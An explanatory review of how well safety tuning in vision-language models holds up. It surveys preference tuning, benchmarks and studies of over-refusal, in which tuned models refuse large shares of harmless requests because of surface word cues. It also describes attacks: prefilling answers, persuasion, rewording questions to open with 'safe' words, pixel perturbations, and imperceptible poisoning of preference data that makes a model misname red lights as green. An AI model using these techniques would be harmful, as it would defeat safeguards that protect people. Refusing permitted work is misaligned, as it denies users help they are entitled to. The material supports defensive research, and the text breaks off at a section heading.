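# How well safety tuning of vision-language models holds up under persuasion, prefilled responses and other attacks

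## Vision-language models, preference tuning and the attacks that test it

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Given a photograph of a kitchen and asked whether anything looks dangerous, it might point out a pan handle sticking out over the edge of the stove. Some papers call this a "multimodal large language model". Developers have begun to use these models in driving, medicine and teaching, where a bad answer can hurt someone.

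Developers usually give a model safety tuning before releasing it. This training comes after pretraining and is meant to make the model refuse harmful requests and behave ethically. One common method, preference tuning, uses pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Many tuned models refuse most obviously harmful requests, but it is less clear what happens when a user argues back, writes the first words of the model's answer, or changes the image. An input designed to make a tuned model do what it normally refuses to do is called a jailbreak, and much of the evidence on how well safety tuning holds up comes from people trying to write one.

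### How an image reaches the language model

A vision-language model usually has three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors. Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token enters the model as a vector. A connector, normally a very small network, converts the image vectors into the same format, so engineers call its outputs visual tokens. The language model then processes the visual tokens together with the user's text and writes the answer.

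Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built LLaVA this way in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, and *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) treats it as the minimal template for the design. The encoder $g$ turns an image $X_v$ into features $Z_v = g(X_v)$, and a single matrix $W$ maps these to visual tokens, $H_v = W Z_v$. Training had two stages, and the encoder stayed frozen in both. The first stage changed only $W$, using 595,000 pairs of images and captions. The second changed $W$ and the language model together, using a further 158,000 conversations, descriptions and reasoning questions about pictures. These examples were not collected to teach the model to refuse harmful requests.

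Newer models mostly keep the three-part design, with a language model much larger than the image encoder. InternVL3.5-14B, which Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe in *InternVL3.5*, joins a 0.3-billion-parameter encoder to a 14.8-billion-parameter language model and passes along 256 visual tokens for each patch of the image. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), a 50-million-parameter connector was enough to link a 400-million-parameter encoder to GLM-5.2, a 743-billion-parameter text model, without changing the text model's weights. Some models depart from this design. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 has a 550-million-parameter encoder, but the 12-billion-parameter version has none and instead feeds squares of raw pixels through one matrix multiplication.

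In either case the language model writes the answer, so it also has to produce the refusal. Developers have often safety-tuned it on text before attaching an image encoder. But that tuning shaped how the model responds to sequences of word vectors, and a visual token need not resemble the vector of any word. A picture of a weapon can therefore put the model in a state that its refusal training never covered. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) describes image input as disrupting the language model's existing safety tuning. It treats the distance between image and text vectors as a hypothesis about the cause, which measurements inside models can help to check. Later training on image instructions can also remove some refusal behaviour, because it changes the language model's weights.

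Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, measured how much refusal depends on the picture. They presented each of 472 harmful intents to ten open-weight vision-language models (whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter) under varying images and wordings. When the text stated the harmful request outright, five of the ten models refused more than 90% of the time, whatever the image and even without one. When the picture showed the harmful activity and a neutral text asked for its steps, refusal ranged from 10% to 93% across models. When the image instead showed the harmful request as written text, refusal ranged from 62% to 100%, with InternVL3.5-8B rising from 58% to 89%.

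These models therefore refuse mainly in response to words, including words they read in an image. Less often, a harmful image could also make a model less likely to refuse a directly stated request. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the refusal rate fell from 91% to 77%. Li and colleagues chose intents that models already refused reliably in plain text, and the pattern may differ for requests where the text tuning is less reliable.

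Images also allow a kind of harm that developers have no reason to anticipate when tuning a model on text. Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026), in *Compositional Unalignment*, give the example of a freezing user who sends a photograph of an open fire and asks for the warmest spot to put both hands. The question and the photograph are each innocent on their own, so a model can only answer safely by working out what they mean together.

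### From imitation to preference tuning

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to teach a model to refuse. Developers collect requests with good answers, which for harmful requests are refusals, and train the model to give each token of those answers a higher probability. The method cannot mark an answer as bad. Wang and colleagues call the use of bad examples the core advantage of the methods that usually follow supervised fine-tuning.

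Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model using people's comparisons of its answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to GPT-3, a text-only model, in three steps. Contractors first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning. They then ranked the model's outputs on 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model so that its answers earned high reward. The contractors preferred the outputs of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

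The reward model is usually based on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a labeller comparing answers $y_w$ and $y_l$ to prompt $x$ prefers $y_w$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. Here $r$ is the reward, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The reinforcement learning step then maximises the average reward minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for drifting from a frozen reference copy of the model.

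Direct preference optimization, or DPO, gets to the same target without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the known solution of that penalised problem. The best model $\pi$ multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

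The term $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor, and it is far too expensive to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one answer from the reward of another, and the Bradley–Terry model needs nothing except that difference. What remains is a loss on answer pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,\Delta(y_w)-\beta\,\Delta(y_l)\bigr),\qquad \Delta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

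Training minimises the average loss over all pairs. In each pair, $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The model being trained is $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen reference, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. The log-ratio $\Delta(y)$ measures how far training has raised or lowered the log-probability of an answer $y$ relative to the reference. A larger $\beta$ keeps the trained model closer to the reference. All logarithms are natural.

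Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and training has so far raised the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 3, both relative to the reference. The preferred answer is then about 7.4 times as likely as it was, and the rejected one about a twentieth as likely. The margin inside the brackets is $0.1\times(2-(-3))=0.5$. Since $\sigma(0.5)\approx0.62$, the loss is $-\log 0.62\approx0.47$, down from $\log 2\approx0.69$ at the start of training, when both log-ratios are 0. The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, so values of −1 and −6 would also give 0.47, even though the preferred answer would be less likely than before training.

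The formula has another gap that matters for safety. The loss depends only on an answer's total log-probability, which is the sum over its tokens. A log-probability gain of 2 can therefore come from the whole refusal or from its opening words alone. When safety tuning mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, researchers call it shallow alignment.

Preference tuning uses the same loss for a vision-language model as for a language model, except that the prompt contains an image as well as text. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SPA-VL*, assembled 100,788 training and test items, each with a question, an image, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Twelve models wrote the answers, and GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, chose the better of each pair for harmlessness and helpfulness. A chosen answer only had to be better than the alternative, so it could still be unsafe. An automatic safety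 classifier rated 11.7% of the chosen answers in the training set as unsafe, compared with 42.2% of the rejected ones. When Zhang and colleagues tuned LLaVA-1.5 on these pairs, they froze the encoder and trained only the connector and the language model.

A training recipe that includes DPO does not necessarily use it for safety. InternVL3.5, for example, goes through supervised fine-tuning, then a stage that includes the DPO loss, then further reinforcement learning. The stated aim of the last two stages is better reasoning.

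### Writing the start of the answer

A language model produces its answer one token at a time, computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary given the prompt and the answer so far. The software picks a token, adds it to the answer and runs the model again. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, write this probability as $P(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before position $t$. They tested only text requests, mostly on text-only models, but vision-language models generate text in the same way.

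A prefill is text that someone places at the start of the model's answer. It fixes the first $k$ tokens, so the model starts generating at token $k+1$ and conditions on the fixed tokens as if it had produced them.

Suppose a photograph shows a red traffic light and a user asks whether the light is green. Suppose the model begins its answer with "No" with probability 0.97 and "Yes" with probability 0.02 (all probabilities here are invented). "Yes" always continues as "Yes, the light is", and the next word is then "green" with probability 0.90 and "red" with probability 0.06. Without a prefill, the model produces the false sentence "Yes, the light is green" with probability 0.02 × 0.90, or about 2%. If someone prefills "Yes, the light is", the probability rises to 90%. The prefill leaves the model unchanged but skips the step at which it was nearly always right, so the answer now depends on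 how well it recovers afterwards. A refusal that depends on its first few words is vulnerable in the same way.

Engineers also use "prefill" in an unrelated sense. In *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), a survey of ways to run these models faster, it means the stage of every ordinary query in which the hardware processes the prompt before the first output token appears.

### What an attacker can reach

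Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine controls how it generates tokens and can prefill its answer with whatever they like. Someone who uses a model through a provider's API can prefill an answer only if the provider accepts a partly written one. The provider can also filter inputs and outputs. Struppek and colleagues point out that local users can switch such filters off, so an open-weight model's safety depends mostly on its tuning.

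White-box attackers can see a model's weights, whereas black-box attackers can only send inputs and look at the outputs. *Adversary-Aware DPO* (Weng, Lou and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of both for vision-language models. A white-box attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the probability of a harmful answer, then raise that probability with pixel changes small enough that the picture looks the same. A black-box attacker can write the request into the image as text or have an image generator illustrate it. On LLaVA-1.5, supervised fine-tuning and DPO both protected less well against the white-box attacks than against the black-box ones.

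Prefilling doesn't fit neatly under either label, because the attacker must control the start of the answer but doesn't need to compute anything with the weights. Persuasion requires only the ability to send the model text. Someone with the weights can go further and retrain the model or alter its internal activity while it runs. Strictly speaking, this is not a jailbreak, because it changes the model itself.

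### Refusing and judging

In this research, "ethical behaviour" can mean either refusing to help with a harmful request or giving a stable moral verdict on whether the conduct in a scene is acceptable.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the moral verdicts of 23 open-weight vision-language models in *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* The models judge scenes from Moralise, a benchmark of images and accompanying text labelled by human experts, and must reply with a single letter. The researchers call a model morally robust if its verdict stays the same under changes that leave the morally relevant facts alone. Some of those changes are adversarial persuasion, meaning argument or invented context, such as a made-up legal or cultural background for a cruel act. A model that gives in to this persuasion endorses something wrong but doesn't provide harmful instructions.

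Researchers sometimes have to separate a model's refusals from its moral judgements. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) turned down the adjustable safety settings of Gemini 2.5 Flash to reduce refusals, because a refusal contains no verdict to study.

Five models appear in both the refusal tests of Li and colleagues and the verdict tests of Liu and colleagues, among them InternVL3.5-14B and Qwen3-VL-8B. InternVL3.5-14B refused 91% of outright harmful requests in plain text and 87% with a harmful image attached. Persuasion flipped 62% to 64% of its moral verdicts, depending on the moral domain. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 97% and 98% respectively, and persuasion flipped 38% to 42% of its verdicts. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because the refusal tests did not use persuasion, which might also have reduced refusals. Still, a high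 refusal rate on plain requests does not guarantee steady moral judgement.

### The measures and what moves them

Attack success rate is the share of attacked harmful requests that get an answer judged harmful. Flip rate is the share of moral verdicts that change under a perturbation that leaves the moral facts the same. Liu and colleagues write a flip as $\hat y_P\neq\hat y$, where $\hat y$ is the model's verdict on the clean scene and $\hat y_P$ is its verdict after perturbation $P$. Because this compares the model only with itself, a model that is consistently wrong has a flip rate of zero. A low rate can also come from poor vision, which is how Liu and colleagues explain why some older LLaVA models hardly ever changed their verdicts when the researchers edited the image.

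Attack success rate has a similar weakness, since a model that refuses everything gets the best possible score, zero. Evaluations therefore need a third measure, over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests because they look harmful. In tests by Li and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-2B refused 6% of harmless questions when they came without an image and 42% when they came with a harmful one. Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, found that models given safety instructions often declined questions about images that they answered correctly under default instructions.

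Lee and colleagues show how much a safety score alone can leave out. They compared supervised fine-tuning on just 1,400 examples with Pragma-VL, a multi-stage method that uses reinforcement learning and a far larger dataset. The safety column gives the share of safe answers on SIUO, a benchmark of dangerous combinations like the fire example.

| Model | Training | Safe answers | Harmless requests refused |
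|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | none added | 26.3% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | supervised fine-tuning | 69.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Pragma-VL | 61.1% | 42.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | none added | 13.2% | 0.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | supervised fine-tuning | 73.7% | 6.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Pragma-VL | 68.9% | 25.0% |

The two methods have similar safety scores, but one of them makes Qwen2.5-VL-7B refuse two in five harmless requests. The small training set was built for this kind of hazard, which probably improves its results, and Lee and colleagues do not claim that the comparison proves the method that uses it is better.

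All these numbers depend on how each study classifies the model's answers. Searching for stock refusal phrases is fast but misses refusals worded differently, so most studies use a judge model, which decides whether another model's answer is harmful. Struppek and colleagues used two. One rates how far an answer would help a wrongdoer from 0 to 5, and an attack succeeds only at 4 or above. The other gives a yes or no. In their headline figures, they count an attack only when both judges deem it successful. Li and colleagues used only GPT-4o, and they warn that its biases may shift the absolute refusal rates, though comparisons within one model should be more reliable.

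The number of tries matters at least as much, and an attack success rate is hard to interpret without it. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 115 attempts is about 90%. Struppek and colleagues made 115 attempts per request, using 23 kinds of prefill in five versions each. For a fair baseline, they also sent every request 115 times with no prefill. Even without prefill, the text-only DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of requests.

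Results also depend on which requests are tested. Struppek and colleagues relied mainly on ClearHarm, a set of 179 unambiguous requests that centre on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Other sets include fraud, hate speech or sexual content, where models and judges differ more on what is acceptable. *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* (2026) reports very different gains from a single training run on a LLaVA model, scored on whether answers were both safe and helpful. The score rose by 8.16 points on BeaverTails-V but by only half a point, to 12.8%, on MM-SafetyBench.

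## Experiments comparing preference data and training losses

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues studied the effect of preference tuning by running the same tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B before and after tuning it on the 93,258 training items of SPA-VL, a dataset of answer pairs. They tuned one version with DPO and another with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that relies on a separate reward model.

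Both versions did very well on the tests of the time. Before tuning, LLaVA-1.5 gave unsafe answers to 44% of the questions in HarmEval, the group's own test, and afterwards neither version gave any. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests in plain text, attack success fell from 98% to 0% with DPO and 0.2% with PPO. Zhang and colleagues also ran AdvBench with an added instruction to begin the answer with an eager phrase, and tuning cut attack success from 99.8% to 0% with DPO and 2.1% with PPO. This attack resembles a prefill, but the model still writes its own first words and can ignore the instruction, so the result is weak evidence about real prefills, a known weakness of DPO.

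Before safety tuning, LLaVA-1.5 obeyed almost every plain harmful request, which left a lot of room for improvement. The best scores also required 30,000 preference pairs for DPO and 90,000 for PPO. With 5,000 pairs, the eager-phrase attack still worked 40% of the time against DPO and 86% against PPO. With 1,000 pairs, it worked more than 95% of the time against both.

The source of the answers mattered even more than the algorithm. Zhang and colleagues ran DPO several times with about 10,000 pairs each, varying which models had written the answers. The eager-phrase attack succeeded 65% of the time when all the answers came from the three safest models, 61% when they came from the five least safe, and 6.5% when they came from all twelve. After PPO with the same amount of data, it succeeded 17.5% of the time. This fits how the DPO loss works, since it trains the model to favor one answer in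 a pair over the other. If both answers are safe or both are unsafe, the pair can't train the model to favor safe answers over unsafe ones.

### Scoring helpfulness and safety separately

SPA-VL gives each pair of answers a single label for both harmlessness and helpfulness. The two can conflict, since a flat refusal may be safer but less useful. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives each pair separate preference labels for helpfulness and safety. Its dataset, BeaverTails-V, has about 32,000 prompts with images. The safety scale runs from −3 to 3, with 0 or 1 for a bare refusal and 2 or 3 for a refusal that explains the danger.

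Ji and colleagues trained two models on these labels. A reward model $R$ scores helpfulness, and a cost model $C$ scores harm. The vision-language model $\pi_\theta$ then has to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the cost at or below zero:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\bigl[R(y,x)\bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(y,x)\le 0$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the training distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and $y$ is the model's answer. The constraint is supposed to hold for every prompt and every answer, which is too strict to enforce directly. In practice, training works with the average reward $J_R$ and the average cost $J_C$, and combines them using a multiplier $\lambda$:

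$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \bigl[-J_R(\theta)+\lambda\,J_C(\theta)\bigr]$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how heavily harmful answers count against the model. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it once the cost drops below, so that helpfulness counts for more again. Ji and colleagues found that an unlimited $\lambda$ could make the model collapse, so they capped it. They also tried fixing $\lambda$ in advance on Qwen2-VL-7B, but the results depended heavily on the value chosen, and extreme values produced gibberish. With the adjustable $\lambda$, the model won about 70% of comparisons on both helpfulness and safety, almost regardless of the starting value.

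These figures are win rates from GPT-4o's comparisons of each tuned model's answers with the untuned model's, so 50% means no change. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on BeaverTails-V, the constrained method won 77% of comparisons on helpfulness and 58% on safety. DPO on the safety labels alone won 79% on safety, and PPO on those labels won 96%. DPO on the helpfulness labels alone won 24% on safety. The constraint therefore prevents the loss of safety that comes from training for helpfulness, but this model gained much less safety than the models trained on the safety labels alone.

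A win rate shows only which answer the judge preferred, and both could be harmful. The main comparison also has no separate jailbreak test, so it is better evidence about the balance between helpfulness and safety than about how long safe behaviour lasts under attack.

Ji and colleagues also checked how much the images in these datasets affect the rate of harmful answers. On SPA-VL's questions, Qwen2-VL-7B gave harmful answers 4% of the time without the image and 11% with it. On BeaverTails-V, adding the image raised the rate from 4% to 28%. If the image hardly affects whether a question is dangerous, a model can learn from the preference pairs while mostly ignoring the image.

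### Pairs that differ only in the image

*ContraSafe-VL* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset in which the image can determine whether a request is safe. For example, asking where to put something so that nobody will notice it is harmless next to a photograph of a wrapped birthday present, but probably not next to one of a miniature camera. The dataset has 10,115 pairs of this kind, in which the text is identical and changing the image reverses the safety label. Another 32,871 unpaired items bring it to 53,101 instances, of which 28,676 are unsafe.

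For many pairs, a large vision-language model wrote a question that seemed harmless on its own but became unsafe next to a particular image. The model then wrote an instruction for changing the image, and an image editor carried it out. Other pairs began with a safe scene, and the edit introduced the danger. If Wu and colleagues had edited in only one direction, a model could have learned to look for traces of editing. Three judge models voted on each version, and a pair stayed in the dataset only if its two versions received opposite labels.

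Each instance also has a preferred and a rejected answer. Nine models answered every question, and two reward models scored their answers for harmlessness and helpfulness. The answer with the highest combined score became the preferred one, and a random pick from the other eight became the rejected one.

Training on ContraSafe-VL adds two losses together. The first is the ordinary DPO loss, which compares two answers to the same question and image. The second, called CoPO, compares two images for the same question and answer:

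$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CoPO}}=-\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,\Delta(y;m,q)-\beta\,\Delta(y;m',q)\bigr)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $y$ is the preferred answer for image $m$, and $m'$ is the other image in the pair. The log-ratio $\Delta$ is the same as in DPO. In the camera example, $y$ might be a refusal. The loss then falls as training makes that refusal more likely given the camera image than given the present image. When $m$ is the present image, $y$ is a helpful answer, and the loss favours that answer given the present image.

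A model can't lower this loss by learning from the text alone. If training changes its answers in the same way for both images, the two $\Delta$ terms are equal and the loss stays at its starting value, $\log 2$. However, a model can lower the DPO loss by learning to prefer refusals whenever a question sounds suspicious.

Wu and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen2-VL-7B by removing the image pairs and the second loss, which gave a worse balance between safety and over-refusal. Keeping the second loss but replacing the contrasting image with a random crop of the original was also worse, which suggests that the benefit depends on images that change what the question means.

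### Five datasets on three models

The same study has the broadest comparison of preference data for this purpose. Wu and colleagues applied supervised fine-tuning to three open-weight models, using 20,000 ContraSafe-VL instances, then preference-tuned each resulting model separately on five datasets. Three were SPA-VL, ContraSafe-VL and the Safe RLHF-V data. The fourth, RLHF-V, consists of human corrections to hallucinated statements about images. The fifth was MM-RLHF, which the survey *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) also places among datasets that penalise hallucinated answers.

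On seven of the eight safety tests, 80 of the 105 scores from preference-tuned models were above 95%. Scores were much lower on the eighth, JailBreakV, a benchmark of jailbreak attacks on vision-language models. The table gives the share of JailBreakV answers that the judge model classified as harmless, so higher is better.

| Training | Qwen2-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
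| none added | 72.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| supervised fine-tuning | 54.3% | 62.9% | 63.2% |
| then RLHF-V | 57.9% | 65.4% | 61.1% |
| then MM-RLHF | 82.9% | 79.3% | 66.4% |
| then SPA-VL | 82.1% | 85.4% | 84.3% |
| then Safe RLHF-V | 76.8% | 87.1% | 73.9% |
| then ContraSafe-VL | 85.0% | 86.1% | 79.6% |

The most worrying result came from the supervised step, which raised Qwen2-VL's average over all eight tests from 71% to 87% but lowered its JailBreakV score by 18 points. InternVL3.5's average also rose, while its JailBreakV score fell by almost 10 points. Someone who looked only at the averages would have concluded that both models had become much safer, when they had become easier to jailbreak. Without any added tuning, Qwen3-VL scored only 60% on JailBreakV, but above 94% on each of the other seven tests.

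Preference tuning then reversed the damage in most cases. Every dataset except RLHF-V raised Qwen2-VL and InternVL3.5 above their original scores. But even with the best score, 87%, about 13% of attacks succeeded, whereas the same model failed on only about 2% of the requests in MM-SafetyBench. None of these runs attacked the model during training, which adversary-aware DPO does.

ContraSafe-VL had the highest average on all three models, between 96% and 97%. It was also consistently best on VLSBench, a multimodal safety test, where it beat the next-best dataset by 4 points on Qwen2-VL. But on JailBreakV, the Safe RLHF-V data did slightly better with InternVL3.5, and SPA-VL did clearly better with Qwen3-VL. Teaching a model to use the image properly may not be the best protection against jailbreaks that work through wording.

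SPA-VL's mix of easy questions, harder questions and statements may be part of the reason. When Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on easy questions alone, the eager-phrase attack worked 24% of the time, compared with 6.5% when they trained it on a mixture of the same size.

Although MM-RLHF is not mainly a safety dataset, training Qwen2-VL on it gave a higher average safety score than training on either SPA-VL or the Safe RLHF-V data. A dataset's main purpose can therefore be a poor guide to its effect on safety.

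Several features of the experiment favour ContraSafe-VL. Only the runs on that dataset used the second loss, so its lead over the other datasets combines the effects of the data and the loss. Every run also began with supervised tuning on ContraSafe-VL examples, so the experiment does not show what preference tuning would do to the original models. SingGuard-8B, which scored the answers, was also one of the three models that had voted on the dataset's safety labels.

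### The price in refused harmless requests

Wu and colleagues also used the MOSSBench and VLSU benchmarks to measure over-refusal on harmless questions with sensitive-looking images. Preference tuning could make over-refusal worse than in the original models, but ContraSafe-VL gave a better balance than the other datasets.

With more training data, safety improved, but over-refusal rose and then fell. With 1,000 ContraSafe-VL examples, Qwen2-VL had an average safety score of 87.9% and refused 4.1% of harmless questions. With 20,000 examples, those figures rose to 95.9% and 8.9%. The full dataset added only one more point of safety but reduced over-refusal to 6.3%. Stopping at 20,000 examples because safety had levelled off would therefore have left over-refusal at its highest.

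Tuning also caused some losses in ability that an over-refusal test doesn't measure. Qwen3-VL's score on MathVision, a test of mathematics with images, fell from 55% to 45% after training on MM-RLHF, but only to 54% after training on ContraSafe-VL.

Supervised tuning can make a model refuse far more harmless requests. In *Safe in Its Own Words*, Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tuned LLaVA-CoT, a vision-language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, on VLGuard, a supervised safety dataset with about 2,000 training images. Attack success on a small version of JailBreakV fell from 35.0% to 0.9%. But the tuned model also refused 86.7% of harmless requests on MOSSBench, up from 16.3%, and 99.8% on a second test, up from 45.1%. Its average on ordinary image-question benchmarks fell only from 61.5% to 60.3%, so those benchmarks barely reflected the rise in refusals.

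Developers often take training answers from a stronger model, whose habits and threshold for refusing differ from those of the model in training. Yousaf and colleagues suspected that this mismatch was part of the problem, so they had LLaVA-CoT write its own answers to the unsafe examples, guiding first its reasoning and then its final decision. Compared with training on a stronger model's answers to the same inputs, average over-refusal fell from 71.7% to 55.9%, and average attack success from 2.8% to 1.7%. On a second model, over-refusal fell by 11 percentage points, but attack success rose from 1.3% to 2.6%. Both models still refused far more harmless requests than they had before safety tuning.

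### When tuning teaches word cues

A model can have high refusal rates on both harmful and harmless requests for the same reason. *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) examined the first words of questions in VLGuard. One question word opened more than 80% of the safe questions, which came with ordinary answers. Another opening word appeared only in unsafe questions, which came with refusals. A model can do well on such data by relying mostly on the first word rather than on what the user wants.

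To test this, Chen and colleagues reworded harmful questions to begin with the word linked to ordinary answers, and harmless questions to begin with the word linked to refusals. The table gives their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard's test questions. They tried three rewordings of each harmful question and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked. They tried one rewording of each harmless question.

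| Training | Harmful requests answered | After rewording | Harmless requests refused | After rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none added | 64.3% | 90.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| supervised, on VLGuard | 0.2% | 55.0% | 4.5% | 91.8% |
| unlearning (NPO) | 2.5% | 12.9% | 2.5% | 11.7% |
| unlearning (RMU) | 1.3% | 10.2% | 1.3% | 7.6% |

The three attempts explain part of the rise on harmful requests, since the untuned model's rate also went up. But a single rewording raised the supervised model's rate from 0.2% to 25%. Paraphrases without the special opening word remained ineffective, which suggests that the word itself caused the increase. Adding noise or blur to the images made almost no difference.

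Chen and colleagues also tried GCG, a standard jailbreak attack that uses a model's weights to compute a string of tokens that makes a harmful answer more likely. It succeeded against the supervised model only 5.5% of the time, about a tenth as often as changing the opening word, so testing with GCG alone would have missed most of this weakness.

The two unlearning methods held up better because they train on harmful examples without pairing them with refusals. NPO is close to DPO but uses only the rejected half of each pair, lowering the probability of unsafe material relative to a reference model. RMU scrambles the model's internal representation of that material. The RMU model refused only 5% of harmful requests and gave irrelevant answers to 94%, which keeps harmful information from the user but doesn't show that the model recognises a harmful request.

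Training on preference pairs does not necessarily stop a model from relying on word cues. Chen and colleagues tested a LLaVA-1.5 model trained with PPO on 30,000 SPA-VL pairs. Rewording an attack once to open with a word rare in SPA-VL raised its success rate from about 12% to nearly 30%, and more rewordings raised it to over 60%. Opening harmless questions with a word common in SPA-VL raised refusals from about 39% to 79%. Chen and colleagues show the same failures for DPO in example conversations but report no rates, so it remains unclear whether DPO is more or less vulnerable than PPO.

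Their measure probably overstates the harm somewhat, because it counts any relevant answer that isn't a refusal as unsafe. An answer that discusses a dangerous request while warning against it could therefore count as a successful attack. This may also explain why their starting figure was 12%, when Zhang and colleagues found no unsafe answers from their PPO model on HarmEval. Refusals of harmless questions also doubled, and that result doesn't depend on how unsafe answers are judged.

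Experiments on text-only models suggest that reducing over-refusal depends more on the training data than on the choice of algorithm. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tuned a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that originally refused 1.7% of harmless requests. Supervised fine-tuning raised this rate to 48.7%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 74.3%. When they added harmless questions containing the same sensitive words as the harmful ones, over-refusal under reinforcement learning dropped to 28.7%, with little loss of safety under normal conditions.

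Chat software wraps each message in a fixed template, and the tuned model had partly learned to refuse in response to that template. Training with the extra harmless questions removed another cue but made the model depend more on the template. When the template was removed, the safety score fell by 6.5 points for the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and by 12.9 points for the model trained with the extra questions. The researchers had to add a separate loss term that trains the model to give the same safe answer without the template.

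ContraSafe-VL's image pairs use a similar idea. Each pair combines the same wording with one safe image and one unsafe image, so the opening word cannot predict whether to refuse. The other 32,871 instances have no such partner, and Wu and colleagues' safety tests did not include the rewording attack. The dataset has a plausible defence against word cues, but nobody has yet measured how well it works.

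### Tampering with the preference data

All of these methods rely on trustworthy training pairs. Jian and Yang (2026), in *DPOison-VL*, showed that a small amount of tampering can change what a model learns from DPO even when every question, answer and preference label is correct. They altered some of the training images in ways that are hard for a person to see, and the model learned to give a wrong answer about certain unaltered images.

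In one test, Qwen3-VL-2B trained on preference data with about 2% tampered examples called red traffic lights green 98% of the time, while still naming green lights correctly 97% of the time. For most other combinations of model and task, the attack needed about 5% tampered examples. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect, so the attack depends on careful design, and the attacker needs access to the model's pre-tuning weights.

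The main tasks involved misnaming a person or a colour, so the experiment doesn't establish that the same amount of tampering could remove refusals. It does show that checking the text and labels of a preference dataset is not enough to detect such tampering. Scores on two general image-question benchmarks changed little after the attack, so a routine test of the finished model could miss it as well.

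## Experiments that put attacks or internal signals into training

The preference datasets described so far contain many harmful requests, but nobody optimised those requests against the model in training. Adversarial training adds that step. An algorithm searches for the small change to an input that does the most damage to the current model, training adjusts the model to behave well in spite of that change, and the cycle repeats. Researchers first developed the method for image classifiers. Lu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, write it as a min-max problem:

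$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\bigl(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is the desired output and $f_\theta$ is the model. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the model's output is from $y$. The change $\delta$ can be no larger than $\epsilon$, which keeps an image looking much the same. The inner maximum represents the attacker's choice of $\delta$, and the outer minimum represents the developer's choice of $\theta$. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training relies on a short search, and the model gets no training against damaging changes that the search misses.

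Attacks are easier to search for in images than in text, because pixel values can be changed gradually, whereas words can't and searching over possible wordings is slow. *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) instead searches for changes to the vectors that represent tokens, then trains the model to choose a safe statement over a compliant one.

### Adversary-aware DPO

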